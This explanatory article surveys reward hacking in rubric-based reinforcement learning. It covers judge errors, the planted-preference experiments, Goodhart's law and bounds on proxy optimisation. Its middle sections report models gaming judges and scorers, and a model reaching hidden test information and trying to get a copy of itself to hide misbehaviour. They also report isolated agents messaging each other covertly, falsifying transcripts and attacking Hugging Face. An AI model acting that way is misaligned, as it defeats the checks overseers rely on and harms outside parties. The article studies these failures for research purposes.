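Across the four runs, the training judge gave credit that the panel rejected in 53,447 cases. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described in one sentence what the training judge had failed to check. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples in the table show how each type of error could arise on the sodium bicarbonate question.

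| What the judge does | Share of cases | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a criterion with several parts when the answer meets only some | 36.0% | The answer shows the calculation but never adjusts the dose for safety |
| Treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The answer recommends 150 milliequivalents without a reason, and the judge assumes the right one |
| Accepts a related or general point in place of the specific one | 29.4% | The answer mentions "side effects" but not the danger of correcting too fast |

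The most common failure, at 32.9% of all cases, was that the judge accepted an answer with only one of two required things. In another 21.1%, the judge checked only that the answer was on the right topic.

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. The team concludes that they are basic limits of checking rubrics with a model rather than quirks of one judge. That may be right, but the same two models described and sorted every case, and their biases could have made the proportions more alike. Marking all the criteria in a single call doesn't seem to cause the mistakes, since the judges' agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points when they marked medical criteria one at a time.

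Rubric writers can prevent many of the errors in the table's first row by splitting a compound criterion into separate ones. Preventing the errors in the other two rows requires a judge that reads more literally, or criteria worded so precisely that a vague answer obviously fails.

The policy had no access to the rubrics during training, so it couldn't target particular criteria, but it could learn habits that earn credit under many different rubrics. If a judge gives credit for mentioning the right topic, an answer that mentions a dozen related topics will get credit for several points it doesn't make. The growth in answer length is consistent with this explanation. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under GPT-4o mini and 2.8 times under GPT-OSS-120B. In science, they grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times, respectively.

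### A warning that needs no second judge

Calling three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that uses only the policy itself. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint they put the rubric into the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it. The gap is the average difference:

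$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

In this formula, $|D|$ is the number of questions, $K$ is the number of answers per question, and $\ell$ is the log-probability of an answer averaged over its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time). The superscript "cond" means that the rubric was in the prompt. The gap is normally negative because the policy is more likely to write these answers when it has the rubric. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4, so each token is on average about two-thirds as likely without the rubric ($e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$). The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

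Answers written with the rubric make a good target because they score well. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model got 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science from the panel. No policy trained against GPT-4o mini came close to those scores without the rubric. This suggests that the model could already meet most of the criteria and mainly lacked information about what they were. Scores with the rubric also stayed steady during training, so a shrinking gap between scores with and without it means that the answers written without it have improved.

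In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Both curves rise quickly and then flatten, so a high correlation is easy to get. It's more impressive that they peaked at about the same time. In the medical runs against GPT-4o mini, the gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score for the 32-billion-parameter policy. Choosing by training reward would have selected a checkpoint at or near the end every time.

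Stopping too late did little harm in these runs. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81% in panel score, while choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13%. The gap seems more useful as a warning that the reward is no longer informative than for picking the best checkpoint.

One major limitation is that it can't detect a flawed rubric. The target is whatever the policy writes when it follows the rubric, so if the rubric asks for the wrong things, the gap will close even as the answers get worse.

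### A correct judge and an incomplete rubric

That appears to have happened in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. The team compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. When the three panel models judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

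| Quality, judged without a rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A better judge reduced the damage but didn't remove it. In the medical runs, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best of the four runs, science with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the version from before training.

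Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and only 8.6% to avoiding something, such as a false statement. Criteria for specific facts alone had 49.4% of the weight. A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way in which an answer might mislead, ramble or exaggerate. Gunjal and colleagues saw no loss when they deleted their few criteria about errors, but Mahmoud and colleagues' findings suggest that having so few was a weakness.

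Training increased the behaviors that the rubrics rewarded. The share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a model can add the same one to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

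These longer answers contained more false claims, but mainly because they contained more claims. Among answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, meeting more inclusion criteria correlated with having more claims (0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20), but almost not at all with the share of claims that were wrong (−0.01). Under their instructions, the judges score factual correctness by the number of errors, with one or two earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. An answer nearly three times as long, with the same share of mistakes, will therefore get a lower mark. The judges were also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

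The 78.4% therefore partly reflects what the team asked the rubric-free judges to value. A patient might share those values, since five false statements in a medical answer are worse than two, even with more correct material around them. But someone who wanted a thorough reference text might prefer the trained model. The instructions didn't single out relevance in the same way, so the drop in relevance is harder to explain as a difference in preferences.

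HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on avoiding something. There, the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model in about 57% of conversations with a clear winner, and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. This fits the team's explanation, although the prompts also differ. The judges' preference also weakens HealthBench as a reference measure, since the policy's HealthBench score rose by almost half in the same run. It rose because HealthBench, too, mostly rewards completeness.

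The study does not establish the cause, because nobody retrained the model with more weight on avoiding errors, which would test the explanation directly. The team ran each configuration only once, so some differences between runs could be chance. Language models also gave every verdict in the study except the expert labels used to check the judges, and those labels were for other rubrics and older models' answers.

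### Planting a preference in the judge

Real judges have many preferences at once, for length, confidence, flattery and so on, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a preference of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

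$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has the planted feature and to 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bonus is $\alpha$, which is 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer worth 0.5 that has the feature scores 1.0 and beats an answer worth 0.8 that lacks it. Because the environment records both scores, the researchers can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus instead of doing better work.

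They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with many specific requirements. For each dataset they planted four preferences, one per run: certain stock words or phrases, a warm closing tone, self-praise within the answer, and a rigid three-part format. The policy exploited the planted preference in six of the eight runs. It didn't exploit the warm tone on VerInstruct or the rigid format on HealthBench, probably because it wrote that way too rarely on those tasks for the bonus to reinforce it.

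The table shows when exploitation began in each of the other six runs and how the model then scored on a test of the skill it was meant to learn. For VerInstruct, that test is IFBench, which measures instruction following. The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench, and a model trained without a planted preference scored 33.3. For HealthBench, the corresponding scores are 42.8 and 47.4.

| Dataset and planted preference | Odds ratio early in training | Step when exploitation began | Test score afterwards |
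|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, stock words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench, stock phrases | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation:

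$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{\text{good}}}{1-p_{\text{good}}} \div \frac{p_{\text{bad}}}{1-p_{\text{bad}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{good}}$ is the share of good answers (those with an ordinary score above 0.5) that have the planted feature, and $p_{\text{bad}}$ is the share of all other answers that have it. If the feature appears in 10% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, the odds ratio is about 0.44. Within each dataset, the policy exploited a preference sooner when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces the feature along with the answers, so the policy reaches the bonus sooner.

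The idea is plausible, but six runs is a small sample, and the pattern doesn't hold as well between datasets. When the researchers doubled the bonus to 1.0, the three-part format on VerInstruct had a slightly higher odds ratio than the stock phrases on HealthBench (0.95 against 0.87), yet the policy didn't exploit the format until step 262, compared with step 70 for the phrases. The table does show that a low odds ratio delays exploitation without preventing it. Self-praise was much more common in bad answers than in good ones, and the policy still learned it on both datasets.

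How fast a feature spreads after the policy finds it seems to depend on how easily the model can produce it. When asked for each feature directly, the untrained model produced the stock words every time, the warm tone 98.67% of the time and the self-praise 95% of the time, but the three-part format only 66% of the time. The format was also the only one of the six exploited features that spread slowly. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus, $\alpha$. A larger bonus did make the policy find the stock phrases sooner, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

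Self-praise took the longest to appear on both datasets and did the most damage, leaving both models with scores well below those they had before training. A developer watching for gaming would have seen no sign of it in the first 400 steps of either run. The stock phrases and the warm tone did less harm on HealthBench, where the models that learned them still beat the untrained model but lost most of the improvement they would have gained from training without the bonus.

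A developer relying on a general chat benchmark could have missed the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct model that praised itself scored 10.5, the untrained model 10.3, and the model trained without a planted preference 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences they planted. If so, a developer who used the benchmark as a reference measure would have kept the worse model.

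Gaming is easier to find in the training log than in a single answer. For example, a reassuring last line looks harmless in one answer but suspicious in nearly every high-scoring answer. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from early and late in training, guesses which habit is spreading, and narrows down when it started. The agent can't see the bonus or the ordinary score. It found the habit in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting points were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them on the format run, where the habit spread gradually. Anthropic's Claude Code, given the same logs without the specialised tools, also found something in every run, but its estimates were off by a total of 198 to 420 steps, depending on the underlying model. A simpler monitor that read the policy's reasoning at fixed checkpoints missed the gaming in three of the six runs. Because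 all six runs contained gaming, the comparison doesn't measure how often any of these detectors would raise a false alarm.

CHERRL is artificial in other ways too. A bonus of 0.5 is very large on a scale from 0 to 1, and a real judge's preferences are likely to be weaker and mixed together. The experiments used only one small model. The ordinary score also comes from a language model, though it differed by only 0.095 on average from the ratings that two of the researchers gave.

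### When nobody knows what the score means

Gaming also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It marks an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same basic set-up. In some attempts, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found material that revealed the expected answer.

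The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three treatments measures what METR wants to know. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody tested. Counting it as success gives the model the same credit for finding the answer as for working it out. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval runs from half a day to more than a year. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark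 scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

A developer who uses a test suite to judge whether training helped has the same problem. If the new model passes more tests and also cheats more, the developer can't tell from the pass rate whether it has become a better programmer.

Some of the model's behavior went beyond getting a better score. OpenAI told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed, and said it would be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer such problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A lower rate of detected cheating can mean either that a model cheats less or that it hides cheating better. METR's evaluation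 shows that one model both cheated and tried to conceal misbehavior, but it doesn't show that rewards for cheating in training caused the concealment.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack deliberately vulnerable software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack. METR concluded that it "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", not by a search for answer keys.

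In ExploitGym, the agents that first looked for ways to cheat were usually those with unsolvable tasks, which existed because the benchmark's developers hadn't realised that some of the vulnerabilities weren't exploitable. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found many tasks that reject correct solutions. Such flaws normally raise concerns about lost learning or unfair scores, but the ExploitGym result is worse. A persistent agent can pass a task with no honest solution only by fooling the scorer, so a verifier that never accepts honest work can encourage agents to look for ways to cheat.

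The agents soon had a way to produce the answers that the scorer marked as correct, but their reasoning shows that they expected it to read the record of each attempt and reject any answer obtained improperly. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't built that check. To get past the check they expected, hundreds of agents worked on ways to make an improper answer look legitimate, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

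Some of the gaming involved falsifying the transcripts themselves. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Developers often use such transcripts to check whether an agent earned its score honestly, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and those checks depend on the transcripts being accurate.

METR's account has gaps. Its small team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The incident happened during an evaluation, and METR didn't examine earlier incidents from training, so it can't show whether these models had learned to attack scorers because doing so had earned them a reward.

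## Why can a signal that correlates with the goal fail once it is optimised?

Before medical training, GPT-4o mini's verdicts mostly agreed with those of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, but the policy still learned to exploit GPT-4o mini's verdicts. Agreement and correlation are averages over all the outputs a policy produces. Selection and training favour the few outputs with the highest scores, which can be very different from the average.

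### One exploit in a hundred

Suppose that 99% of a policy's outputs are ordinary. Their proxy scores and goal scores (how good they really are) each follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. The other 1% are exploits with a proxy score of 4 and a goal score of −2. Over all outputs, the mean proxy score is 0.04, the mean goal score is −0.02, and the variances are 1.1484 and 1.0296, so the correlation is

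$$\frac{0.99(0.8) + 0.01(4)(-2) - (0.04)(-0.02)}{\sqrt{1.1484 \times 1.0296}} = \frac{0.7128}{1.0874} \approx 0.66$$

A proxy with a correlation of 0.66 looks useful. Now suppose a developer uses it for best-of-n. If any of the n outputs is an exploit, it almost always wins, because an ordinary output scores above 4 only about once in 32,000 draws. If none is, the winner is the best-scoring ordinary output, whose expected goal score is 0.8 times $m_n$, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Therefore

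$$E[\text{goal}] \approx 0.99^n (0.8\, m_n) - 2\,(1 - 0.99^n)$$

| n | Chance of at least one exploit | $m_n$ | Expected proxy score | Expected goal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 1.03 | 1.15 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.77 | 2.10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.51 | 3.45 | −0.53 |

The expected goal score peaks at 0.93 when n is 12 and drops below its starting value when n is in the mid-60s. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

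Best-of-n depends on how good the outputs near the top of the proxy's range are. If $g(u)$ is the average goal score of outputs at percentile $u$ of the proxy, the expected goal score is $\int_0^1 g(u)\,n u^{n-1}du$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the condition for the best n, which comes from setting the derivative to zero:

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

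The factor $1 + n \log u$ is positive only above the percentile $e^{-1/n}$, which for n = 12 means the top 8% of outputs. Drawing more outputs shifts weight from the rest to this top group, so it helps only while the top group is better than the rest on a weighted average. In the example, nearly all of the top 1% are exploits.

If 1% of a policy's outputs are exploits, best-of-n sampling leaves that share unchanged, but reinforcement learning can make it grow. In a GRPO group with one exploit and 15 typical ordinary outputs, the exploit has an advantage of about +2.7, so the update makes exploits more likely and later groups contain more of them.

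### Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton apply David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four mechanisms.

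The mildest is regressional. A high proxy score is partly luck, so the goal score is usually less impressive. If the proxy equals the goal plus independent noise, and both are normal with mean 0, then

$$E[\text{goal} \mid \text{proxy} = x] = x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

The fraction is positive, so this mechanism makes progress slower than the proxy suggests but never reverses it. A reversal requires another mechanism, such as extremal Goodhart, where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds outside the original range. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths that people rated, but not at ten times those lengths. The exploits in the worked example have this effect.

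Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but the agents that tried to make improper ExploitGym answers look legitimate were doing something close to it.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal correlate because something else affects both. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward for length will produce longer answers without making them more informative.

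After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The investigators first identified patients whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

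Irregular beats can be a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them doesn't repair the damage. That would explain why the drugs didn't help, but the extra deaths mean they also did harm that the proxy didn't measure, probably by triggering more dangerous rhythms. The correlation was real, but it came from patients whose heartbeats nobody had altered, so it couldn't predict the effect of altering them.

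### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe however a policy improves its score. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi) > J_{\text{goal}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the goal.

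The simplest example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because a plan with a higher reward never cleans fewer rooms than a plan with a lower one. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms.

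The robot has only eight possible plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a simplification of this kind that is unhackable, differs from the goal, and doesn't give every policy the same score. But a language model chooses its outputs at random, and training can adjust the probabilities by any amount. When the set includes all such randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the goal does or gives them all the same score.

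A small example shows why this is so demanding:

| Answer | Goal score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Dangerous | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks all three answers correctly. However, a policy that gives the excellent answer 70% of the time and the dangerous one 30% of the time averages 0.7 on both measures. A policy that always gives the good answer averages 0.9 on the goal but only 0.5 on the proxy. The proxy would also need the right gaps between the answers' scores to rank these two policies correctly.

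The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. But the definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, including pairs that training would never reach. In the table, a policy that fully maximised the proxy would always give the excellent answer. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that a particular training run will go wrong.

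### What the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when optimising a proxy that omits part of the goal must eventually do harm. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy includes only some of the attributes.

Their main example is an online content recommender. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

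| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for large gains in revenue and engagement, and total utility rises. Later, the same kind of trade lowers total utility, but the proxy still rewards it. If optimisation converges, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum.

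Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which total utility must eventually fall below any given level. Changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns make the first condition likely, because each extra unit of revenue adds less utility while each further unit of well-being lost reduces it more.

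The crucial assumption is that the attributes compete for resources. This is reasonable for the medical rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which rewarded extra facts and disclaimers at the expense of concision. It is less reasonable when an unmeasured attribute usually improves along with a measured one, as when fixing the bugs that make a program fail its tests also makes it more reliable for users.

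### Measured curves

Measuring how far optimisation can go before it backfires requires the true scores of a huge number of outputs. Human ratings would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

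They measured how far the policy had moved with $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence that RLVR uses as its drift penalty. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score, set to 0 for the starting policy, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. In both curves, the first term represents the early gains and the second represents the growing damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores peaked later and higher.

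The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a curve fitted after seeing all the data. The formulas are still empirical, and the reinforcement learning one can't hold very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. The gold standard is itself a model, so the experiment misses any fault it shares with the proxies.

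Policy size mattered less than expected. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same distance and had similar gaps between proxy and gold scores. Mahmoud and colleagues later found much the same with rubrics.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The paper's measure of true quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers.

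Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

Their theory treats the true scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. The comparisons give no information about responses that nobody compared, so a policy's expected gain can't exceed that of the best response in the dataset, however far the policy is allowed to move. This limit depends on the logarithm of the amount of data, so it rises slowly. If every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the theoretical limit by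 only about 10%.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in their results. It describes how much a policy can gain but not how badly it can do if it moves too far, so it complements the earlier curves.

A proxy that is more accurate on a fixed dataset isn't always better to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained judges to choose the better of two stories, then used them to train story-writing policies. Some judges reasoned before answering, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained against them had lower peak ratings from the gold evaluator.

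With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By the time it had fallen that far, a policy trained against the same model before any judge training was rated 542. The policy trained against the verdict-only judge peaked at 961.

This comparison doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit, because the two types of judge were also trained differently. The gold evaluator was also a verdict-only model, trained in the same way as the verdict-only judges, so it may have given higher scores to policies that had learned to score well with similar judges. A follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. These objections apply less to a comparison among the reasoning judges, in which some partly trained judges produced better policies than later, more accurate versions of themselves.

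### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a drift penalty based on KL divergence, such as the one in RLVR, can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

Suppose that the proxy score is the goal score plus an error, and that under the starting policy the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy behaves like the old one 99% of the time and produces outputs with an error above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. That adds at least 10 to its average proxy score. The divergence is roughly

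$$0.01 \times \log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} \approx 0.09$$

so the penalty hardly notices the change. With errors above a million, the policy could get the same increase by producing such outputs just 0.001% of the time, and the divergence would be only about 0.0002. The proxy score can therefore rise as far as one likes with almost no divergence and no improvement in the goal. If the error followed a standard normal distribution instead, an error above 1,000 would be so unlikely that producing one 1% of the time would cost a divergence of about 5,000.

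Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal score has no upper limit. As the penalty weakens, the best policy's goal score grows without limit. The worked example behaves similarly at very large n, because its exploits never score above 4 while ordinary outputs have no ceiling. With 100,000 draws, there is about a 96% chance that some ordinary output scores above 4, and the expected goal score recovers to more than 3. Real scores usually have a ceiling, so a developer shouldn't count on this recovery.

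The team examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Their scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The team also searched for text that the larger model overrated, but using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a divergence of about 13.

A rubric score between 0 and 1 can't have unlimited errors, so the catastrophic result doesn't apply to it directly. The reassuring theorem doesn't apply either, because it assumes that errors are independent of the goal. Exploits break that assumption because they score too high on the proxy and low on the goal.

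### A guarantee near the starting policy

The results so far don't show how much a measured correlation does guarantee. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a signal that correlates with the goal under a base policy, meaning the behaviour the designer had in mind or sampled when choosing the proxy. It defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy did. This definition is narrower than the one used so far, since the worked example wouldn't count as hacking until n reached the mid-60s.

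One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of other vehicles. The goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let the motorway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000.

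Their lower bound follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. Let $G$ be the goal score and $P$ the proxy score, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy $\pi_0$, with correlation $r$. Then write

$$P = rG + \varepsilon$$

The first part follows the goal. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is uncorrelated with the goal under the base policy and has mean 0 and variance $1 - r^2$. For a new policy $\pi$, taking averages and rearranging gives

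$$E_\pi[G] = \frac{1}{r}\left(E_\pi[P] - E_\pi[\varepsilon]\right)$$

A developer can measure the new policy's proxy score but not how much of the increase came from $\varepsilon$. However, the average of $\varepsilon$ was 0 under the base policy, so it can rise only if some outputs become more likely and others less so:

$$E_\pi[\varepsilon] = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\varepsilon(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right) \le \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

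The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{(\pi(y) - \pi_0(y))^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Putting these together gives the bound:

$$E_\pi[G] \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(E_\pi[P] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues replace the outputs $y$ with the situations an agent reaches and the actions it takes there. The table shows the bound for the worked example, converted back to the original goal scores.

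| n | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed goal score | Actual expected goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | at least 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 7.3 | at least −0.20 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 46 | at least −3.02 | −0.53 |

At n = 4 the bound guarantees a real improvement. By n = 16 it guarantees nothing useful, though the policy still performs well. At n = 100 the exploits contribute about 39 of the 46 in $\chi^2$, because their share of outputs has risen from 1% to 63%. An output that is rare under the base policy hardly affects the correlation $r$, however large the proxy's error on it, so $r$ becomes less informative as such outputs become common. The bound doesn't cover behaviour that the base policy never produces.

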